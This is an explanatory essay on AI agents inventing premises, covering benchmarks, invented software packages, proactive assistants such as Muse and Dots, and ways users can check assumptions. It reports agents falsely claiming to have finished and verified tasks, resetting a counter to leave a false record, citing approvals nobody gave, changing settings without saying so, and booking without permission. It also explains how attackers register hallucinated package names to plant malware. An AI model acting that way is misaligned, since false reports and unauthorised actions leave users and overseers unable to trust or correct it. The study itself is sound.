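Researchers can see whether agents recover only if they let them finish. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which offices use for messages, files, project tracking and scheduling. The tasks needed an average of 5.3 calls to the software and as many as 24. In about two-thirds of the tasks, the agent had to look up identifiers that the request didn't supply, which gave it many chances to make one up.

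Pysklo and colleagues scored each run by comparing the contents of the software before and after. The agent had to make every required change, and any other change counted as a failure. This method would catch `timeouts.yaml` as an unexpected addition, however convincing the agent's report was.

They then had a language model look for 31 kinds of error in the transcripts. The table lists the main kinds of hallucination with invented examples from the timeout task.

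| What the agent invents | Example |
|---|---|
| A parameter, such as an identifier, name or date | "The setting is called `payment_timeout`" |
| A state | "The file currently sets the timeout to 10" |
| A capability | "The service reloads its settings automatically" |
| An action | "I timed a slow payment" |
| An outcome | "Slow payments now have 30 seconds" |
| Other context | "As the setup notes explain" |

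Of the 3,955 runs in the final analysis, 36.8% contained at least one hallucination. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. These figures exclude invented parameters, which Pysklo and colleagues grouped with misused parameters in a category that affected 43.3% of runs. They also classed a guess that the agent failed to check as a reasoning error. No single figure therefore covers all invented premises, and some of the hallucinations counted were false reports at the end of a run that no later step depended on.

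Gemini 3 Flash opened a private conversation in Slack and received its identifier, `DUPUX56JRI2`. Two steps later, with the right identifier still in its context, it used an invented one, `D01L06A7W3N`, and Slack returned an error because no such channel existed. Anthropic saw a few similar cases while monitoring Fable 5.1, which replaced the web address of an internal resource with one that had the wrong ending. This kind of mistake is fairly easy to find when it produces an error message, but harder if the invented identifier happens to belong to someone else's channel.

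In a case closer to the timeout example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in Box and add eight files to it. Box had introduced the commands that let programs manage hubs only in July 2025. Working without documentation, the model tried to use a different feature called collections. The software returned empty values, and a further check found only a collection called "Favorites", but the model reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. When given the documentation, it completed the task and checked the hub's contents properly.

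Half the analysed runs included documentation, and in those the hallucination rate was 21.2 percentage points lower. If the two groups were about equal in size, that implies a rate of roughly 47% without documentation and 26% with it. Missing knowledge evidently caused much of the hallucination, but documentation didn't eliminate it. The rates also depend on the judgments of Gemini 3 Flash, which was one of the nine models tested.

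Some agents corrected themselves. In Linear, one agent asked for a nonexistent list called `issueStates`, then switched to `workflowStates` when the software suggested it. Runs in which the agent looked up a correct value scored significantly higher for eight of the nine models, and runs in which it repeated a failed action unchanged scored lower for eight. These are only associations, since an agent may repeat itself because a task is hard. But they fit the timeout example, where a single lookup before writing would have been enough.

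### Software packages that nobody wrote

Researchers have probably counted invented software packages more thoroughly than any other invented premise. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes a program may include a package that doesn't exist, and researchers can check whether it exists by looking up its name in the registry.

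A study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented in 2025, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models of the 2024 generation and checked whether the packages they named existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on five newer models and found rates between 3.63% and 5.02%, only about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. According to a talk abstract from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, the five were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. All five were out by March 2026 and some are smaller models, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

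The abstract gives higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. These seem to come from an earlier version of the study, which used outdated package lists and overlooked that a package's name in a program can differ from the name used to install it. For instance, `import cv2` needs a package called `opencv-python`, so a test that looks up `cv2` may wrongly count it as invented. Python's built-in modules cause a similar problem, because they don't need to be on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, including small open ones. Without a correction for built-in modules, the rate would have been 32.3%.

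The type of request matters at least as much as the model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages at rates of 0–10% on routine requests and 40–73% on requests designed to induce this error.

Package names are also an example of premises that aren't independent. If each name independently had a 4% chance of being invented, a program with ten of them would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one invented name. But *Slopsquatting*, which reports the security company TrendAI's own test of 100 tasks, found that most outputs contained no invented names, and that two to four tended to appear together when a task combined several unfamiliar libraries. The calculation therefore probably greatly overstates the risk for a program that uses ten popular packages and understates it for one that uses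 ten obscure packages. Coding agents that could search the web invented about half as many names.

An invented package is ordinarily a minor nuisance, because the installation fails and the error shows that the package doesn't exist. But attackers can register a name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malicious code, which is known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, even though the premise that the package does what the program needs is still false. Raj and Sahu's detector therefore looks up the name first, then checks the package's details for suspicious signs.

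An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reran real users' requests on newer models and found that most of the invented names were one-offs. But the study of five models found 104 names that all five had invented, and at least 23 of the names the models suggested had already hosted malware that the registries later removed. Both findings can be true, since a short list of recurring names is enough for an attack.

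Invented packages can also spread like the settings in `timeouts.yaml`. In January 2026, a nonexistent package called `react-codeshift` reached 237 code repositories through AI-written "skills", files of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) attributes the finding to the company Aikido Security. A search of those repositories would have found hundreds of apparent uses of the package, though they may all have come from a single invention.

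### Planning faults in Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic described planning faults in Mythos 5.1. In work at the company, the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", fails to verify important claims and exaggerates how complete its work is. It also sometimes repeats actions that aren't working. Anthropic gives no rates or examples, but considers the model's weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models.

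This is consistent with the audit in which Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs less than previous models, because a model could report every file and message accurately and still state a guess about something it never looked up.

The other faults appeared mainly in biology tests, in which experts and non-experts worked with the model on difficult research problems. The model extended the user's framing without challenging it, so weak questions led to weak answers. It proposed overly optimistic plans and reassured users about obstacles until the users objected. Some plans were unworkable because they ignored limits the user had stated, such as available staff or laboratory space.

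It also missed how errors compound over a long programme of work. The earlier arithmetic suggests how this can happen. A researcher who asks about 20 steps in turn might correctly hear that each one is 97% likely to work, but if the steps are independent, the whole programme has only about a 54% chance. Both the researcher and the model could overlook this if the researcher never asks for the combined figure and the model doesn't question how the problem has been divided up.

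Some of the biology tests used a version of the model trained only to be helpful. Anthropic suspects the faults were somewhat stronger in that version, though it saw similar weaknesses in the released model. The tests also set a very high standard because they were meant to find out whether the model could replace rare scientific experts. These tests are weaker evidence about how the model would plan a change to a payment service.

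The false premise was of a different kind in the rare case where Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, reset a counter after praise from a made-up user. The model did not need to guess what a person had said, because the messages were in its context window. Resetting the counter also left a false record. An agent that later found the counter at zero could reasonably infer that someone had responded to an alert, just as the second agent in the timeout example trusted the configuration file. Anthropic has also found the model citing approvals that nobody gave.

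An invented premise is harder to catch when one agent gives work to another. The second agent may see only the first agent's summary of what the user wants, so it has nothing to compare the summary with. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to distort a user's intent in this situation, though changes to the company's safeguards and instructions could also explain the difference.

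## Tasks that an assistant suggests without being asked

A user who receives an unprompted suggestion has no request to compare it with, and neither does an agent that has only another agent's summary to work from. The user has to decide whether the need described in the suggestion is real.

Assistants that suggest tasks without being asked reached millions of people in late 2026. Meta released Muse in September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes one of OpenAI's examples, in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot spotted this, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

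### From an inbox to an invoice

An assistant goes through up to four stages to produce a suggestion like this, and it can invent something at any of them. The table uses a made-up freelance writer as an example.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What it might invent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads emails, files, calendar entries and stored memory | An email in which an editor accepts an article |
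| Inferring a need | Concludes that the writer forgot to send an invoice | A deadline for invoices |
| Proposing a task | Offers to invoice the magazine for £400 | The fee |
| Beginning the task | Drafts the invoice and sends it | The writer's approval |

Stored memory, the text the assistant saved in earlier sessions, adds a risk to the first stage. If the assistant made up the £400 fee and saved it, the assistant will find the figure in memory in later sessions and may treat it as a record, much as the second agent trusted `timeouts.yaml`.

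At the second stage, the assistant has to go beyond what the user wrote without making things up. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants handle unstated needs, counts a response as proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation implies but doesn't state. In one of its examples, a user preparing a design review mentions that a coordinator is away and some drainage notes are unresolved. Based on these details, the model suggests marking the drawings as preliminary and adding a log of known issues, neither of which the user asked for.

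Often the need is something the user has not done, which is harder to establish. The writer's assistant concludes that he never sent an invoice only because it can't find one. If he submits invoices through the magazine's website, his inbox will look the same as if he had forgotten.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that covers the second and third stages. The model receives the user's last few activities and the current one, infers what the user is working on, and then has to "generate ONE short, specific, actionable suggestion". It must avoid generic suggestions, such as opening the last file, and base the task on particular files or topics when a separate component has supplied them. This should help with grounding, but if the records contain little of interest, the requirement to be specific may encourage the model to make up a detail.

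The user can compare the result of a requested task with the request, as Smith compared 72 eggs with his shopping list. But if the assistant suggests a task unprompted, the user can only check it against the records behind it, which the assistant may not show. Without those records, the user has to rely on memory. People forget things, which makes reminders useful but also means people can't easily tell when one is false. If an assistant tells the writer that he forgot an invoice and he can't recall it, he may have forgotten it or the assistant may have made it up.

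### How the same suggestion can be wrong in different ways

Suppose the writer's assistant suggests that he invoice the magazine for his article, and he rejects the suggestion. The cause could be any of these:

| What is true | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| He never wrote an article for the magazine | The assistant invented the premise |
| He sent the invoice yesterday, after the assistant last checked | The data was stale |
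| The editor wrote "we'd love to run this someday", and the assistant took it as an acceptance | The assistant misread the data |
| He wrote the article as a favour and doesn't want to be paid | The suggestion was well founded but unwanted |

A suggestion may fail because it relies on stale data, refers to an article the model invented, or offers a favour the writer doesn't want. A product that records only "accepted" or "dismissed" can't distinguish these failures, although they need different fixes. More frequent checks would help with stale data but not with an invented article. Learning the writer's preferences would help with unwanted favours, but could make an invention more convincing.

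*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensors to follow what its user is doing, and gives examples of unwanted suggestions. The assistant offered price comparisons to people who were browsing products, and bus times for stops they rarely used. The products and stops were real, but human annotators had marked these moments as not needing help. Users might still have found some of the offers reasonable.

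Unwanted suggestions can be a burden even when each one makes sense. Schwartz (2026), in *I believe in AI. But my AI assistant gave me more work*, describes finding 156 items on a daily to-do list. Some overlapped, some were reminders about other reminders, and some covered work already under way. The last group seems to come from stale data, but nothing in the account suggests that the assistant had made up a project.

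An agent can also mistake a user's remark for an instruction and start work that the user didn't want. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, reports that during a series of experiments, Claude would respond to an offhand comment or a question meant for later by changing several settings in the next run without saying so. Breunig had to find the changes and repeat the runs, and has had similar trouble with models from other companies.

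These are two people's accounts of their own work. Breunig similarly says that recent online complaints that Claude sabotages projects rest on screenshots and hearsay, without full records of what the model did.

### How Dots work

When nobody is using a dot, OpenAI's AI agent, it reads the apps that the user has connected and "looks for ways to help in the background", which OpenAI calls proactive research. Users can connect more than 4,000 apps, and the dot reads the connected ones with tools that can't change anything. Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). They can suggest or complete next steps, but ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

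On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases within ChatGPT also need the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

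These limits apply mainly to the last of the four stages. A model with read-only access can't pay the wrong bill, but it can still misreport what the bill says. User approval can also miss a false report, since someone who approves a refund request because the dot reported a $300 price drop has probably not checked the price. OpenAI's examples are all successes, so they don't show how often a dot reports a price drop that never happened.

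### What Meta's employees saw

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. According to the posts, Muse gave made-up information about purchases and sent people messages about orders they had not placed, a childcare request nobody had made, and bank balances that weren't theirs.

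While one employee was using Muse for weather and tide information for fishing, the agent reported bank balances of $2722.58 at Capital One and $5899.57 at Charles Schwab. Balances that are exact to the cent look as if they came from a record. The employee had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that the figures belonged to someone else.

In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to hallucinate messages in response (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). The engineer added that the invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. In *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*, Ma (2026) also reports false updates on people's Bitcoin balances.

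If the engineer is right, Muse was in much the same position as a model asked to summarise a missing report. The prompt called for a message, but on a quiet day the records contained nothing to write about. The bias towards money and security may simply reflect how often real notifications concern those subjects.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, that the company had already addressed them, and that the examples were isolated incidents. Ma calls the messages confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had made up the sensitive data or shown people someone else's.

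Meta could probably settle this by searching the records of what the agent had read. If "2722.58" appears there, Muse passed real data to the wrong person, and if it doesn't, Muse most likely invented the figure.

The evidence varies a good deal from case to case:

| Reported case | Evidence | Did Muse invent a premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders never placed, a childcare request never made | Internal posts that Reuters reviewed, plus Meta's general explanation | Probably, unless they belonged to other users |
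| Bank balances in a fishing chat | One employee's post, plus the same explanation | Either that or it leaked real data |
| An offer to message a seller about a coffee table | One employee, who wrote that it was "not my conversation" | Unclear, for the same reason |
| A reminder to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app | One employee's post, and tests that reproduced the access | Apparently not |
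| A non-refundable Airbnb booking made without permission | One employee's post | Unknown, since it may simply have acted without approval |

The Signal reminder is the best documented case, but it is mainly a privacy problem. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. It could on an Android phone, through notifications, and on a Mac, through accessibility and screenshot tools, but not on an iPhone. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so they confirmed its access but did not reproduce the unprompted reminder.

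None of this shows how often the fault occurs. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November, and two dozen posts from employees could reflect a very rare fault or a common one that few people reported. Meta also says that its employees use different versions of Muse from those available to the public.

### Benchmarks of proactive assistants

Researchers usually score proactive assistants on how well they choose when to help. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of assistants that watch a task from the user's viewpoint, lists precision, recall, F1 and false-alarm rates among the common measures. Each study used its own kind of data, so the survey doesn't compare the systems' scores. These measures can show that an assistant spoke at the wrong time, but not whether it made up its reason for speaking.

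*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes 64 proactive tasks on a simulated Android phone. The agent gets no instruction, only the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past actions. It has to act, ask or stay silent. For example, ordering coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning may be right for one person and wrong for another. A second model plays the user from a hidden profile and answers if the agent asks.

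Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84.4% of the easy tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones. Chen and colleagues classed 60% of its failures as unwarranted interventions and 20% as failures to act when it should have. The success rates imply only 20 failures, so about 12 were unwarranted interventions. That category covers both acting on an invented habit, such as ordering coffee for someone who never buys it, and misapplying a real one, such as ordering it on the user's day off.

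*Speak When You See It* (2026) studies an error closer to inventing a fault in a program. It tests assistants that watch a video of someone doing a task and warn of mistakes. The model can speak every five seconds, and a single false alarm means it fails the whole step. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, failed 56.3% of the mistake-free steps because of false alarms, and the newer Qwen3.8-Max failed 52.9%.

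Frequent checks explain part of this. If a model raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of its checks, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

In a one-minute step with 12 checks, a false-alarm rate of 6.7% per check would spoil about 56% of steps. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that checks an inbox once an hour. If it invents a reason to write in one check out of 1,000, it has about an even chance of doing so at least once in 30 days.

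The researchers also tried a rule that ignored the video and always raised an alarm after 25 seconds. It got F1 scores of 0.316 and 0.373 on two sets of videos, while Qwen3-VL-2B got 0.074 and 0.147. A system can therefore get a decent F1 score without using any evidence from the video.

### A benchmark that counts unsupported evidence

Pei, Wang and colleagues' *HALO* (2026) is the most useful test for invented premises. It has 400 scenarios involving 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet. Each scenario unfolds over four to six events, such as a new message or a changed appointment, and contains one real need, which might be a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an opportunity. The agent can search a database and text files without limit before it takes one action or none.

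Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The table shows results for the five proprietary models as percentages of all their responses.

| Model | Took no action | Acted too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
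| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |

The two best models were also the ones that most often did nothing. Across all ten models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. In one scenario, a stored note authorised the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Opus 5.5 found this restriction but still added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator marked as excessive.

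Annotators could also flag a rejected response for another problem, and they flagged 503 for unsupported evidence. That is 14.1% of the rejections, 6.3% of all responses, and about 7% of the cases in which a model intervened. They flagged another 128 responses as contradicting the facts and 291 as irrelevant, so the benchmark counts unsupported suggestions separately from unhelpful ones.

The 7% is the best available figure, but it only approximates the rate of invented premises. Pei and colleagues don't break the category down, so it may include made-up appointments, made-up phone numbers in otherwise sound reminders, and conclusions that a real record doesn't justify. The figure could also miss some inventions, because each flagged response has only one category and annotators didn't flag responses they accepted.

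The instructions probably lowered the figure as well. Pei and colleagues told the models to intervene only when useful, and not to invent records or missing details. A product that prompts its agent to re-engage users creates very different conditions. Every HALO scenario also contains a real need, even if it isn't yet time to act on it, so the benchmark barely tests what an assistant does when nothing needs doing. Pei and colleagues warn that their scenarios don't measure how often failures occur in everyday use.

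*AURA* (2026) gives a smaller count. It tests assistants in a simulated town with 20 named places and five named characters. The researchers checked 50 responses for names that didn't exist in the town and found them in two. One response recommended The Cozy Corner Cafe, although the town's only café was the Sunrise Cafe. The observed rate is 4%, but with so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Checking only names would also miss an invented appointment with a real character.

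### The missing measurement

No published benchmark yet measures how often, in ordinary use, a proactive assistant bases a suggestion on a need it invented. A test could measure this by combining HALO's human judgements with a complete record of what the assistant read.

Researchers would set up accounts with known emails, files, calendar entries and memories, and let the assistant run for several simulated weeks on its normal schedule of background prompts. Some accounts should contain nothing that needs attention, because a prompt to engage the user is then most likely to make the assistant invent something. Others should contain old records that later ones replace, so that researchers can identify suggestions based on outdated data.

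For each suggestion, annotators would list the premises and look for each one in the record. Pysklo and colleagues already have a suitable category for requested tasks, which covers information that does not appear in the prompt, the earlier steps or the software's responses. Annotators would mark each premise as supported, stale, misread, taken from another account or invented. They would judge separately whether the user would have wanted the suggestion if its premises had been true.

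Finding a matching record doesn't prove that the assistant used it. Researchers could check this by running the assistant again on the same account with the record removed. If it still reminds the writer about his unpaid article after they delete every trace of the article, it didn't get the premise from his email.

Evaluations should report the rate of invented premises both per suggestion and per day. An assistant that makes two suggestions a day and invents the premise of 5% of them produces, on average, one invented premise every ten days. An assistant that makes 20 suggestions a day and invents the premise of 2% of them has a lower rate per suggestion but produces four in the same period.

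### What users gain

Proactive assistants can be valuable even if they are sometimes wrong. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, describes reminders to answer messages before a stated deadline, and suggestions of related emails that would have taken many minutes to find by hand. Siegler also argues that suggestions help people who don't know what to ask for, but that people will turn the service off if it makes too many. An assistant that made no unprompted suggestions would avoid inventing needs, but it would also fail to alert the user to a rise in an internet bill.

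In HALO, annotators accepted 401 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 559 interventions, or about 72%. Whether that is good enough depends on how long it takes to check a suggestion. If a good suggestion saves $s$ minutes, a share $p$ of suggestions are good and checking each one takes $c$ minutes, the average gain is

$$ps - c.$$

Siegler gives five minutes as a modest saving per task. At HALO's 72%, a suggestion that takes half a minute to check would save the user 3.1 minutes on average. If the user has to search an inbox for four minutes to find out whether the need is real, they would lose 0.4 minutes on average. The formula leaves out the harm from acting on a false suggestion, which could be much larger.

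Suggestions also seem to improve when the agent has better evidence. HALO's annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the agent had read relevant database records or files, and 40.8% when it hadn't. The gap was about 9 percentage points after Pei and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and situations. They don't report whether unsupported evidence also became less common.

An assistant that has read a record can link to it. If it says only "Your internet bill has gone up by £9", the user has to look for the bills, but with links to the October and November bills, the user can check the claim in seconds. The link needs to open the original record, because a model that can invent a need can also invent a quotation to support it. Even then, the link confirms only what the record contains. Both bills may be real, but the extra £9 may be a one-off charge for a new router rather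 than a rise in the monthly price.

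## How a user can check the starting assumptions

If a suggestion doesn't link to its source, the user has to decide whether to look for it. The best time to look is usually before any work begins. A user who checks only whether the steps fit together will approve a consistent plan even if its premise is false.

A plan's premise is usually quicker to check than the finished work. If the plan assumes that a project has a file called `config/timeouts.yaml`, a developer can see in seconds that it doesn't. Reviewing the completed change takes much longer, and by then the agent has created the file, so looking in the folder no longer reveals the mistake.

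### What developers tell their users

Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to separate research and planning from coding "to avoid solving the wrong problem". In plan mode, the agent can read files and answer questions but can't change anything until the user approves a plan. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a course lesson for engineers, adds that changing the approach at this stage only means editing a document.

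The lesson suggests asking what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. Claude could answer all three questions well about a plan to edit `timeouts.yaml` even if the file doesn't exist. Anthropic's request that the plan list the files to be changed is more useful here, because the engineer can check whether they exist.

Anthropic also tells users to skip the plan if they could describe the change in one sentence. But a task that small, such as "Raise the payment timeout to 30 seconds", may still need someone to check its premise.

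OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives more general advice, which is to treat a reply as a first draft, open the linked sources, and verify quotations and references to outside documents. It also warns that a confident answer isn't necessarily reliable. This is sensible for a finished reply, but it doesn't tell users to check the premise before they ask for hours of work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes a little closer by suggesting that users tell the model, "Push back if my assumptions are wrong", though this covers only the user's assumptions and not the model's.

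### When a check is worth the time

Let $q$ be the chance that a premise is false, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal this, $W$ the cost of the work that would be wasted, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays on average when

$$q\,d\,W > c.$$

Suppose 5% of an assistant's suggestions have a false premise, a two-minute check finds 80% of them, and a false premise would waste three hours. The check then saves

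$$0.05 \times 0.80 \times 180 = 7.2 \text{ minutes}$$

on average, for the two minutes it takes. With the same check, the user would break even on a task that could waste 50 minutes, or with an assistant that got the premise wrong about 1.4% of the time.

The wasted work may be less than the whole task. An invented package name may waste only a minute of the user's time. If an agent does three hours' worth of work in ten minutes, the main loss is the time the user spends reviewing and undoing it. But $W$ should include any harm the user can't undo, such as a password sent to the wrong person, so a check can be justified even on a very short task.

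How likely a check is to find the mistake matters as much as the effort it takes. Rereading the plan takes little time, but it will almost never reveal that a file is missing.

### Checking one suggestion

Suppose an assistant tells the organiser of a charity dinner that the venue has cut its capacity to 80, and offers to redo the seating plan and write to the 40 guests who no longer fit.

The organiser should begin by listing what must be true for this to make sense. Cheng, in *Assumption Harvesting*, describes a small workshop that taught people to ask almost exactly this about a model's answers. Here the list might be:

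| What must be true | Where to check |
|---|---|
| The venue has announced a limit of 80 | The venue's email, or a call to its manager |
| The limit covers the room and date of the dinner | The same email and the booking |
| About 120 guests have accepted | The guests' replies |
| Nobody has already dealt with the problem | A message to the other organisers |

The organiser checks the limit first because the other work depends on it and they have heard of it only from the assistant. If the limit is false, there is no need to count the guests.

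It helps for users to list the starting assumptions themselves before asking the assistant to do so, because an assistant that treats an invented email as real may not list it as an assumption. The assistant's list can still include something the user missed. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered*, a short online lesson from 2026, recommends first asking what is missing or unconfirmed, and asking for the answer only in a later message.

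Next, the organiser asks the assistant which email the limit came from, who sent it, and when. These details are easier to check than a general assurance that the venue has been in touch.

The organiser then opens the email in the mailbox instead of asking the assistant to read it back. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found that models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a made-up figure that appeared only in the question. A genuine quotation can also mislead. The manager may have written that the upstairs room will hold 80 people from April, while the dinner is downstairs in March. In that case, the assistant misread a real email and there is nothing to fix.

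If no email mentions a new limit, the venue may still have one, and the user can call to check. A calendar note saying "capacity 80" would not confirm the limit if the assistant wrote the note.

The organiser should approve work only after that. If the limit is real, the assistant could redo the seating plan straight away but hold the letters until the organiser has read them, because a new seating plan is much easier to reverse than 40 withdrawn invitations.

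Cheng's pilot suggests that people may need help listing a model's assumptions. In interviews before the workshop, none of the eight participants described systematically looking for the assumptions behind a model's output. Once they saw a list, they could often pick out the fragile ones. This is weak evidence, since the participants were self-selected and Cheng designed and taught the workshop.

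However, a list of assumptions may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. One possible reason is that a list shows what an agent assumed but not whether it was true, so the organiser in the dinner example still has to open the email to check.

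### Asking the model to look for false premises

Instead of opening the email, the organiser could tell the assistant to watch for false assumptions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports a pilot that gives a reason to be cautious about this shortcut. The pilot, whose hypotheses and design were fixed before it ran, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 240 questions from Reddit users, half of which had false premises.

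With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt also told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made both models object more often, but gave them little or no help in telling which questions had false premises.

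Many of the objections were also wrong in their details. In an automatic comparison, the objection matched the dataset's correction for only 47% of Llama's false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's. The comparison may have missed some correct objections that were worded differently.

Half the questions in the pilot had false premises, which makes the instruction look more useful than it would be in practice. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* examined 100 real questions put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. At that rate, Llama would make about 10 justified objections and 50 unjustified ones per 100 questions, so only one in six would be right. That is tolerable if the user can quickly check each objection against an email. A user who accepted every objection without checking would abandon more than half of the sound tasks.

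The same study had a more recent commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge individual assumptions. With web search, the model rejected 96% of the false assumptions in a set of questions about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones. Turning on its reasoning mode made it reject even more of the true assumptions about cancer.

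When the researchers weighted their results by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored better than any method of checking its premises. That score counts a needless correction as heavily as a missed one, but someone about to spend three hours on a task has more reason to accept needless corrections.

A model's failure to object is weak evidence that a request's premises are sound if the user hasn't told it to check them. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested models without such an instruction on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations. One was for a book printed in type larger than 12 points, although the model's data didn't include type sizes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected between 58% and 60% of the faults.

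It may be weaker still when the model can use the premise. Madiraju added unsupported statements to arithmetic problems. When a question included the statement that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, a model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead gave a price of $3 for each item Jones sold, the model calculated $42 without comment. Across four small and medium-sized models, the models objected 8 to 30 percentage points less often to statements that allowed a calculation than to statements that didn't. Madiraju notes that accepting a price the user supplied can be reasonable. But the premises a model invents for a plan are nearly always usable, because the plan depends on them.

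Madiraju also tried telling one small model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. A different prompt or a larger model might do better, but telling a model to check doesn't reliably make it check better.

### Asking the model for its reasons

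The organiser might instead ask, "Why do you think the venue has cut its capacity?" The model would generate new text in reply, based on the conversation and the question itself. The reply could be accurate, or it could be another invention, like the misread line that the shopping agent offered as the reason for 72 eggs.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may make up an answer when someone asks whether it wrote an essay. Madiraju cites two 2023 studies which found that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Breunig says a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even for a good decision, so an apology isn't evidence of a mistake.

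Breunig still thinks the question is worth asking, because the answer often points to a forgotten detail hundreds of lines back. The user can then read that line and use it, rather than the explanation, as evidence.

*Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sources could help people judge how much to rely on the recommendation. It is therefore better to ask the model which email an assumption came from than to ask why it made the assumption.

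### Asking a second model

A second opinion is most useful when the two advisers make different mistakes. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Imagination* that language models often make similar mistakes. They had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one of four options as correct. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the marked answers.

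No option was really correct, so a model with no clues should have matched the marked option 25% of the time. When the models answered, they matched it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% on questions based on a paragraph that the question-writing model had invented beforehand, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

Part of this agreement came from clues in the wording. For example, the option marked as the answer was often the longest in the paragraph-based questions. When the researchers tried guessing, they got 35% of the ordinary questions and 55% of the paragraph-based ones right. The models did much better, so they seem to share habits of invention that go beyond obvious clues.

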